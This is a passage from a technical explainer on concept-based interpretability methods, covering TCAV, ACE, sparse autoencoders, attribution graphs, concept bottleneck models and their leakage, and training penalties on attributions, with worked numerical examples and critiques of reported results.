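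In the two-unit example, both units might respond to stripes. A collection whose striped and random pictures differ mainly in the first unit gives a vector close to (1, 0), and one whose pictures differ mainly in the second unit gives a vector close to (0, 1). In the table of gradients, none of the four zebra pictures has a positive first component, and all four have a positive second component. So the TCAV score for "striped" is 0 with the first collection and 1 with the second, even though the network and the zebra pictures are the same.

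Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors but didn't report how much the TCAV scores changed, so the example illustrates a possible effect without showing how common it is. They found similar differences with two other methods. When they explained the class "hockey arena" as a weighted sum of concepts, the concepts were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20K, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. They also labelled 123 of the network's units by the objects that activated them most, and 60 units got very different labels from the two collections. One unit was labelled a "pool table" detector using ADE20K and a "horse" detector using Pascal.

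They recommend example pictures that resemble the network's training data. An analyst can also compute the vector separately from two collections of pictures and check whether the conclusion stays the same. Kim and colleagues suggest sorting other pictures by how closely they match the vector. When they sorted striped pictures by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, so the vector had picked up suits. They also train some vectors to distinguish related concepts, such as striped pictures from dotted and meshed ones, so that the vector captures stripes rather than texture in general.

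A second problem is that concepts are often harder to learn than the scenes they are supposed to explain. This matters because people who read that a network recognized a bathroom by its toilet assume that it detected the toilet first. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a network's activations to measure how easily they could learn each concept and scene. On a scale where higher means easier, "bathroom" scored 43, "toilet" 40, "shower" 19 and "bathtub" 11. The median was 7.6 for all concepts in a widely used collection and 37.5 for the scenes.

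A network can combine many weak clues, so a correct explanation can include concepts that are harder to learn than the class. For example, if eleven independent clues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 92% of the time, and each clue is then harder to detect than the class. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a concept has to be easy to learn for the explanation to be correct. Still, a concept that is much harder to learn than the class is a poor candidate for the main reason behind a prediction, and it may just tend to occur in the same pictures.

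Long lists of concepts don't help readers either. Among 125 crowd workers, those who checked a picture for 8 concepts recognized 72% of the concepts it contained, while those who checked for 32 recognized 57%. People given 8 concepts correctly guessed which of four classes the network had chosen 65% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only example pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using no more than 32 concepts, but some methods use more than a thousand.

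### Concepts that nobody chose in advance

TCAV tests only the concepts that an analyst thinks of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues tried to remove this limit with a method called ACE (*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, 2019).

ACE takes about 50 pictures of a class and cuts each into 15, 50 and 80 patches, to capture whole objects as well as parts and textures. It enlarges every patch to the network's input size, runs it through the network, and groups patches with similar activations. After discarding outliers, it treats each group as a concept and computes its TCAV score. For police vans, the important groups included tires and the police logo, but not the asphalt under the van.

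The groups made sense to people. When 30 participants picked the odd one out of six patches, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for concepts labelled by hand. When they were asked to describe a group in one word, 56% on average chose the same word or a synonym.

For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48. They then pasted patches of each class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network recognized more than 80% of these collages, including collages of basketball jerseys. So the network can recognize some classes without seeing the object's structure. But the collages are unfamiliar inputs, and they don't show how much the network relies on jerseys in an ordinary picture that also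 contains a ball and a hoop.

### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

A list of sensible concepts with importance scores can still be a poor summary of the network. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested this by calculating the class scores from the explanation alone. If $c_k$ measures how strongly concept $k$ is present and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance for class $i$, the reconstructed score is

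$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_k.$$

They deliberately kept this step simple, because it stands for what readers have to do in their heads to get from the explanation to the prediction. They then converted the scores to probabilities and compared these with the network's own:

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - \hat{p}_i|.$$

If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the explanation implies 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the error is 0.3, although both rank the same class first.

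The table shows the results for a network that sorts photographs into 101 classes. Each method found five concepts per class. The last row is a control with random concept vectors and random importance scores.

| Method | How it finds concepts | Error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition of the activations | 0.93 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | Vectors that preserve the network's accuracy | 0.88 | 6.3% |
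| CRAFT | Factorization into non-negative parts | 0.88 | 90.6% |
| ICE | Factorization into non-negative parts | 0.63 | 98.9% |
| MCD | Several directions per concept | 0.43 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | As MCD, with better image segments | 0.38 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many directions, few active at once | 0.20 | 99.2% |
| Random control | – | 0.88 | 1.3% |

Part of the error may come from a mismatch of units. Some methods produce importance scores that only rank the concepts and aren't designed to add up to a class score. Suppose the network gives one of 101 classes a score of 10 and the rest 0. An explanation that got every score right except for a factor of ten would have an error of 0.97. But a wrong factor wouldn't change the order of the classes, and the explanations also ordered them poorly. The rank correlation with the network's order was 0.37 for the sparse autoencoder and 0.15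 or less for the other methods. The explanations usually identified the winning class, but they gave little information about why the network scored it above the second or third.

Earlier tests had not detected this. When Kumar and Ahuja replaced the importance scores with random numbers, the measure published with ICE still rated the explanation as perfect, because it doesn't use those scores. Their own measure passed this check, but it applies only to a network's last layer. It also doesn't measure readability, since the most faithful explanation of that layer is its list of weights.

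### Where in the picture, and what

TCAV and ACE describe a whole class and can't show which part of one X-ray mattered. Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat, Dreyer and others introduced in 2022, splits an ordinary heatmap into one map per concept. Like layer-wise relevance propagation, it passes the class score backward through the network. At a chosen layer, it keeps one unit's share of the score, sets every other unit's share to zero, and continues back to the pixels.

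Suppose the score for "dog" is 10 points, and three units in a late layer receive 6, 3 and 1 of them. Keeping only the second unit gives a heatmap whose scores add up to 3, and this heatmap might cover the snout. To find out what the unit stands for, the analyst looks at the parts of other pictures for which the same unit received the largest shares. If these are all snouts, the explanation for this picture is that a snout contributed 3 of the 10 points.

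This answers the objection that a highlight shows a place and leaves the reader to guess the property. However, someone still has to guess when they look at a handful of examples and decide that they show snouts. The maps also have the same weaknesses as the rule that passes scores down. With the $z^+$ rule, the maps for different units could become nearly identical after enough layers, for the same reason that the maps for "cat" and "dog" did. Comparing the maps of two unrelated units in the same picture would reveal this.

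### Naming units from a class hierarchy

Concept induction replaces the analyst's choice of names with an automatic search. Given positive and negative examples, it looks for a description that fits all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, or comes as close as possible. Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*, drew the descriptions from Wikipedia's category system, which they had cleaned up into a hierarchy of about 1.9 million concepts.

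They first tested whether the results made sense to people. The program used the objects labelled in two sets of photographs, such as bedrooms and parks, to list up to seven concepts that distinguished the first set from the second. The 296 participants preferred this list to one made from shuffled photographs 87% of the time. They preferred a list written by people to the program's list, also 87% of the time. The experiment didn't involve a network, so it shows that the descriptions are readable but not that they explain a model.

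*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) applies the idea to the 64 units in one layer of an image network. The positive examples for a unit are pictures that activate it, and the negative examples are pictures that don't. The program's best description, such as "door", becomes a hypothesis about what the unit detects.

The next step is to test the label on new pictures. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), the researchers download up to 100 pictures for the label from Google Images and run 80% of them through the network. If at least 80% of those activate the unit, they accept the label and run a statistical test on the other 20% of the pictures.

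In the semantic match test, the 80% threshold applies to recall and sets no limit on precision. Suppose doors appear in 2% of all pictures, and a unit responds to 85% of the pictures with doors and 20% of the rest. The unit passes, but only 8% of the pictures that activate it contain a door. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) reports that units sometimes respond to pictures outside their label, so the first label only partly describes what activates a unit. It also reports that further tests confirmed 14 of the program's second-best descriptions.

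An accurate label also doesn't show that the unit matters for the prediction. A network may contain a unit that detects doors well but has no effect on the class in question. To test whether a unit matters, the analyst has to change its activation and see whether the output changes.

### Sparse autoencoders for language models

Explanations of language models need named concepts more than explanations of image models do, because a highlighted word is ambiguous. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a syllogism about Socrates. If an attribution highlights "Socrates", the model may be responding to the name itself, to its role as the subject of a premise, or to the capital letter.

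Single units are no clearer. A language model represents more concepts than it has units in a layer, so most units respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations $a$ as a sum of many learned directions $d_i$, only a few of which are active at a time:

$$f_i(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (a - b) + e_i\big), \qquad \hat{a} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(a)\, d_i$$

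The number of directions $m$ is much larger than the number of units. The weights $w_i$ and the constant $e_i$ determine when direction $i$ is active, and $b$ is a constant offset. Researchers usually call the $f_i$ features, but "latents" avoids confusion with the features of the input. In the basic version, training minimizes the difference between $a$ and $\hat{a}$ plus a penalty on the total size of the $f_i$.

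With two units and the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) is either 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. The total is 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours using the third direction alone. This direction then plays the same role as a concept vector in TCAV, except that nobody had to collect examples for it. An attribution can score each latent by its strength times its effect on the output,

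$$\phi_i = f_i(a)\; d_i \cdot \nabla h(a),$$

which is gradient times input with latents in place of pixels.

The latents come without names, so a language model often reads passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a description, such as "references to legal contracts". Another model then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent responds to new passages. If the predictions are good, the latent counts as interpretable.

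Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to language models with random weights. Across many sizes of Pythia model and several ways of randomizing them, SAEs for the randomized models often got scores similar to those for the trained models. One likely reason is that text is itself highly structured. A latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe, and even a random network can pass on which word it received.

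This doesn't make the latents of a trained model meaningless, but their readability can't show that training produced them. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks and measures of how abstract a latent is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds subtler controls, such as randomizing only one block of layers or using a partly trained copy of the model. For example, if a concept appears just as clearly after a tenth of the training, it can't explain an ability the model acquired later.

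### Latents that mix or duplicate meanings

A description can also score well while missing a second meaning. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on about 0.01% of words, and a description that mentions only Socrates. A random sample of 1,000 words has about a 90% chance of containing neither, in which case the description gets a perfect score by predicting "inactive" for every word.

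They therefore showed a language model three passages at a time, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the latent's range, and had it order them using the description. Guessing would be right one time in six. They tested more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs and grouped them by dominance, the average share of total activation a latent accounts for. Dominance matters because a few latents account for much of the activation. The ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, made up a median of 7.8% of the activation, and over 30% in some SAEs.

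The order was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The difference was statistically significant and held up under several checks, but it was small, and two of the seven SAE types didn't show it clearly. It justifies checking the dominant latents separately, but hardly justifies distrusting all of them.

Duplication may be the more serious problem for attributions. Zhang and Wang found that dominant latents were also more likely to have a near-copy that pushes the model in almost the same direction. In an SAE for a small Pythia model, one latent was active on 316 words, around "the", and another on 57 words, around possessives such as "whose". Only 7 words activated both. Yet adding either latent's direction to the model's activations on test prompts usually raised the score of the same next word, "aim", by a similar amount.

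A reader who looks at one prompt sees only the latent for "the" and concludes that the article mattered. On another prompt, the same effect appears under the label "possessives". Because these latents split the credit across prompts, the split is even harder to notice than when two correlated columns in a medical table share the credit for kidney function within a single patient. Comparing the directions $d_i$ of the most dominant latents shows which of them may belong together.

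### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how latents influence one another on the way to an output. Lindsey and colleagues used one to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Its latents come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates what certain layers compute instead of reconstructing their activations. Each node is a latent active at a particular word, and each arrow has a score for how much one node contributed to the next. The researchers then remove the weak arrows and combine latents that seem to mean the same thing.

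In another example, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" leads to a group of latents for Texas, which combine with latents for "capital" to lead to "Austin". A heatmap over the words could only have highlighted "Dallas", "state" and "capital", whereas the graph includes Texas, which is not in the prompt. The graph also contains a weaker, direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

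The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, and people decide which latents to group under "Texas", so confirmation bias can affect the grouping too. Lindsey and colleagues therefore intervened in the original model, replacing the activity of the Texas latents with that of latents for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". We would not expect this result if people had given a plausible name to unrelated latents. This is good evidence that the Texas latents influence the answer, but it doesn't show that the graph is complete.

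If switching off the Texas latents had left the answer unchanged, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the direct path from "Dallas" or a duplicate group of Texas latents might have produced the answer instead. To rule this out, researchers have to switch off the suspected paths together as well as one at a time.

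## Building concepts and expert knowledge into the model

Researchers had to search for the Texas latents in a model that nobody had trained to use them. Developers can instead choose the concepts first and train a model that has to use them. They can also keep an ordinary model and penalize it during training when its attributions conflict with expert knowledge.

### Concepts first, then the answer

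Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network in two. For knee X-rays, the first part $g$ predicts ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second part $f$ sees only these ten scores and predicts how severe the arthritis is:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Suppose $f$ computes the severity as 0.3 + 0.9 × narrowing + 0.6 × spurs. With a score of 2 for narrowing and 1 for spurs, the severity is 2.7. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can set that score to 0, and the severity falls to 2.1. She can read each concept's contribution from $f$, so she doesn't need a separate attribution method for that step. But she still doesn't know which pixels led to the spur score from $g$.

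Someone has to label the concepts in the training data, though not in new images. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, $f$ learns from the predictions of an already trained $g$. In joint training, both parts learn together, and a weight $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count relative to errors in the answer.

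| Training | X-rays: error in grades (scale 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the X-rays, where a sequential model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. It did lower performance on the birds, though joint training made up most of the difference. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% when Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers to predict the same attributes from an ordinary network's activations, much as TCAV finds its concept vectors.

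To simulate an expert's corrections, a program replaced predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting just two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with the birds, though it took several to make a large difference.

These results are probably better than a real expert would achieve. Radiologists use the same ten findings to assign the severity grade, so each correction reveals part of the answer. For the birds, Koh and colleagues gave every member of a species the same attributes, decided by majority vote, so a "corrected" wing colour describes the species and may not match the bird in the picture. They acknowledge that the bird results are optimistic and that studies with people would be needed to confirm the benefit for radiologists.

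Correcting concepts can also make predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ to 0.01 for the X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The scores labelled "bone spur" and so on no longer matched those concepts well, and $f$ had learned to use whatever information the scores contained instead.

### What a concept score can hide

A concept score can be correct and still contain information about something other than its concept, which is called leakage. Suppose a network gives every X-ray without a bone spur a bone-spur score of 0.02 if the arthritis is mild and 0.04 if it is severe. Both scores mean "almost certainly no spur", so a test of concept accuracy would not detect the difference. But $f$ can learn to tell 0.02 from 0.04 and use that to grade the arthritis, and a radiologist who reads "no bone spur" would not know that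 the grade depended on this score.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the answer $y$ that the exact scores $\hat{c}$ add to the plain yes-or-no concepts $c$:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If half the X-rays without spurs show severe arthritis, the word "no" leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The scores 0.02 and 0.04 remove all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit. If they matched the severity in only 90% of cases, it would be about 0.53 bits.

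Leakage doesn't require a network to learn a secret code. A simple concept predictor computes $p_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Anyone who has the score can undo this step:

$$\log \frac{p_j}{1 - p_j} = w_j \cdot x$$

A model with two inputs and two concepts might give the concept scores $\sigma(x_1 + x_2) = 0.88$ and $\sigma(x_1 - x_2) = 0.27$. Undoing $\sigma$ gives $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ and $x_1 - x_2 = -1$, so the input was (0.5, 1.5). The two scores reveal the whole input, whatever the concepts are called. Rounded to "yes" and "no", they would reveal only that $x_1 + x_2$ is positive and $x_1 - x_2$ is negative. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains leakage similarly, as structure that survives when the network projects the data onto a few concept scores. An image has far more pixels than there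 are concepts, so only some of its information gets through.

This explains a strange result in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Concept scores helped with a task even when the concepts were unrelated to it, and the advantage of exact scores over rounded ones grew as the researchers added more random concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) adds evidence from saliency maps for the part of the network that predicts the concepts. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), that study showed that exact scores let $f$ use information about other concepts or about the answer. The experiments with random concepts are more convincing because they don't depend on the reliability of a saliency map.

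### Remedies for leakage

Independent training doesn't reward leakage, because $f$ learns only from the true concepts and never learns what a score of 0.04 means. In the bird experiment, the independently trained model made more mistakes than the jointly trained one before any corrections, but it benefited more from them. Some of the joint model's higher initial accuracy may therefore have come from leakage, but Koh and colleagues didn't measure this.

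Another remedy is to round the scores before passing them to $f$. This also discards uncertainty, since a probable spur at 0.55 and an obvious one at 0.99 both become "yes". Rounded concepts can still leak information if training rewards wrong values. A jointly trained network could report calcification in severe cases that have none, because this makes the predicted grade more accurate.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* tested three other remedies: training the concept predictor before choosing a task, adding unnamed dimensions to absorb the extra information, and making the concept scores uncorrelated. None prevented leakage completely. Some later models represent each concept with a whole vector to gain accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this tends to amplify leakage. The paper describes the ideal score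 as sufficient (it contains everything about its concept) and minimal (it contains nothing else), but ordinary training rewards only sufficiency.

A simpler warning sign is a model that is too accurate. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the highest accuracy achievable from the true concepts. If the true concepts allow 80% and the model reaches 85%, the leakage is 5 percentage points. But a model that often gets the concepts wrong could leak heavily and still reach only 78%, and its measured leakage would be zero.

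### A language model with built-in concepts

A concept bottleneck for ordinary text needs far more than ten concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. They work at Guide Labs, which built the model, and all the results below are the developer's own.

To obtain the concepts, they had another language model tag 44 million short passages. A program grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, a language model named the groups, and the team merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then used these concepts to label the training text, about 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

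Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked tokens. Just before it chooses a token, its internal state is split into three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of named concept $i$ and $K_i$ is its vector. Likewise, $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the strengths and vectors of about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model forms by itself. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the two sums leave out. The score of a possible next token $y$ is $\bar{h} \cdot W_y$, where $W_y$ is that token's vector, so the score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder.

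Suppose the token "goal" has a score of 10, with 3 points from named concepts such as "football", 6 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the remainder. Madsen and colleagues' measure of "concept contribution" would be 90%, because it counts named and unnamed concepts together, but a reader could understand only the 3 points from named concepts. The reported figure for Steerling-8B is 87.6%, which doesn't show how much comes from named concepts.

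Steerling-8B also attributes its output to the words of the prompt and to training data. For the prompt, it uses integrated gradients with the mask token as the baseline. This baseline is sensible because the model saw masked tokens throughout training and learned to treat them as missing information. The model was trained on the two ends of the path from the mask to the word but not on the blends in between, so Madsen and colleagues overstate the case when they write that it was trained on the states along the path.

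For training data, the program retrieves passages that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues state that this shows similarity, not influence. The search also relies on another model's representation of the text, and a small network translates between that representation and Steerling-8B's. The similarity therefore only partly reflects how Steerling-8B represents the text.

### Do the named concepts mean what they say?

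In a test of the concept names, people saw words typical of the passages labelled with a concept, and in 55% of responses they judged that the words formed a recognizable concept. In a second test, covering 34 concepts, they rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 on average, and names written by other people 3.50. These results are good evidence that the names fit the text, but they don't show that the vectors inside the model have the same meaning. To test the vectors, Madsen and colleagues had a language model compare each concept's name with the tokens its vector promotes most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

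They acknowledge that leakage is a problem here too. A concept called "sports" might also contain information about gender, in which case its contribution to the output would be correct but its name would be incomplete. To counter this, they often use the labelled concepts in place of the predicted ones early in training, as in independent training. They later phase this out completely so that the model learns to work with its own predictions. None of their four measures of interpretability tests directly for extra information in a named concept.

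Steering is a more practical test, which adds a concept's vector to the model's internal state to see whether the model then produces text about that concept. After the main training, roughly a third of the 72 concepts tested never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model had never encountered such changes in training. After they trained it to respond to these changes, the score that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 before that extra training. So building a concept into the model's calculation didn't guarantee that people could use it to control the output.

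### The cost in performance

Madsen and colleagues write that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. On seven benchmarks, it averages 51.6% and the six other models average 57.8%, which is close to the claim. It beats two older models among the six, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but trails OLMo 2 7B by almost 16 points. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averages 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks, about a quarter lower than the 45.4% average of five comparable models.

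These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the concepts on performance, because the models also differ in training data and computation. Smaller models that Madsen and colleagues trained with and without the concept layer are more informative. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't change with scale. However, their fitted curves imply that models with concepts improve faster as computation increases. They attribute this to a disadvantage of the smallest models, in which the concept layer makes up as much as 89% of the parameters, compared with about 4% at full size. Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 the fits predicted. A second 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer would settle the question, but training one is expensive.

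### Penalizing the wrong attributions

A hospital that has no labelled concepts may still know that a tag in the corner of an X-ray is irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turn such knowledge into part of the training loss:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk} \Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

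- The first term rewards right answers. Here $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives class $k$ for example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise.
- The second term penalizes wrong reasons. An expert sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 if feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and to 0 otherwise. The model pays for any gradient with respect to a forbidden feature.
- The third term is a standard penalty that keeps the model's weights $\theta_i$ small.

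The logarithms in the penalty matter when the model is confident. Suppose a model with two classes gives pneumonia a probability $p = \sigma(w \cdot x)$, and the tag has weight $w_t$. The gradient of the probability itself with respect to the tag is $p(1-p)\,w_t$. At $p = 0.99$, that is only about $0.01\,w_t$, so a confident model could rely heavily on the tag and incur almost no penalty. The gradient in the formula is $(1 - 2p)\,w_t$, or $-0.98\,w_t$, so the penalty reflects nearly the full weight of the tag.

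Ross and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. When the researchers penalized gradients on the squares, test accuracy returned to about 96%, the same network's accuracy on digits without squares.

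They also combined measurements of flowers with measurements of tumours, so that either kind was enough to predict the label. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. With the penalty, removing them barely changed accuracy.

An expert may not have to annotate every picture. In a small artificial dataset where two rules were equally good, annotating 50 pictures (0.2% of the total) was enough to make the network switch rules, as long as every training step included some of them.

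Later methods penalize other kinds of attribution. Erion and colleagues (2021) penalized expected gradients. Their method can also be used to encode general preferences, such as similar scores for neighbouring pixels, though that preference is harder to justify than a preference for ignoring a hospital tag. Rieger and colleagues (2020) penalized contextual decomposition scores, which measure the contribution of a group of features, so an expert can forbid a whole patch and not just its separate pixels.

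### Acceptable attributions from an unchanged shortcut

A penalty on attributions rewards a model for changing its attributions, and dropping the shortcut is only one way to do this. Let $t$ be the brightness of a hospital tag, with 0 for absent and 1 for present, and suppose the network adds the following amount to its score for pneumonia:

$$r(t) = \min\big(1, \max(0,\, 4t - 1.5)\big)$$

This function is flat at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ and rises only in between. Every X-ray has either no tag ($t = 0$) or a complete one ($t = 1$), so the gradient is zero on all of them, which makes the penalty zero too. The saliency map therefore shows no reliance on the tag, but removing the tag still lowers the score by 1, so the network relies on it as much as before.

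Integrated gradients would detect this, because they include the rise between 0 and 1 and give the tag a score of 1. But they can still miss a network's reliance on the tag's absence. Hesse and colleagues' skin lesion network, for example, relied on the absence of coloured patches even after the researchers had penalized the credit given to the patches.

After such training, a clean saliency map is weak evidence that the network is sound, because the training would have produced a clean map even if the network were flawed. A different attribution method might reveal the flaw, but it can also miss it.

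### Testing with the shortcut broken

A more reliable check is to measure performance on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. Ross and colleagues did this with random grey squares, and their results show that the penalty changed what the networks relied on as well as their gradients. However, the networks were small, and the researchers knew exactly where the shortcuts were because they had planted them.

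Koh and colleagues ran a similar check on concept bottleneck models. They cut the birds out of photographs and, for training, placed each species on its own kind of background, such as a forest path. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds among the species. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Several species share each attribute, so a background predicts "black wing" less reliably than it predicts a species.

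Despite this improvement, the bottleneck models still got about half the birds wrong, compared with 20% to 24% on the original photographs. The share of wrong attributes also rose from about 3% to 7%, so the backgrounds had probably affected the concept scores. Koh and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes between training and use.

Accuracy on an ordinary test set can be a misleading guide for choosing $\lambda_1$. If the test set comes from the same hospital as the training data, the tag still predicts pneumonia, so a network that ignores the tag will score worse than one that uses it. A developer who chose $\lambda_1$ by this accuracy might set it to zero. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. In their experiments, setting $\lambda_1$ wrong by a factor of ten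 made little difference, but much larger values made the network no better than guessing.

When the shortcut is unknown, nobody can mark it in $A$ or build a test set without it. For such cases, Ross and colleagues train a series of networks and forbid each one to use the features that had the largest gradients in the earlier ones. An expert then picks the network whose attributions look best. On the digits with grey squares, the second network ignored the squares, although some later ones used them again. The method can uncover a rule that ordinary training would miss, but the expert may choose the most plausible network instead of the most reliable one.

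### When the expert is wrong

A penalty enforces an expert's mistaken beliefs as strongly as the correct ones. A pathologist who believed that only the cancer cells mattered could have penalized a network for using the surrounding tissue, which turned out to be strongly associated with survival in breast cancer. In a concept bottleneck, leaving the tissue off the list of concepts would have a similar effect, unless information about it leaked through the other concepts' scores.

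Experts are especially likely to exclude suppressor variables, because these look irrelevant to anyone who knows the disease. In the earlier example with two instruments, subtracting the second reading from the first always gave the right diagnosis. If an expert excludes the second reading because it has nothing to do with the disease, the best remaining rule is to use the sign of the first, which is right for only 69% of patients.

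Developers can detect this kind of mistake by comparing the model on new patients with one trained without the penalty. If the expert was right to forbid a hospital tag, the penalized model should do better at hospitals where the tag has no link to pneumonia. But if the expert forbade a useful correction for noise, it will do worse wherever the instruments work the same way.
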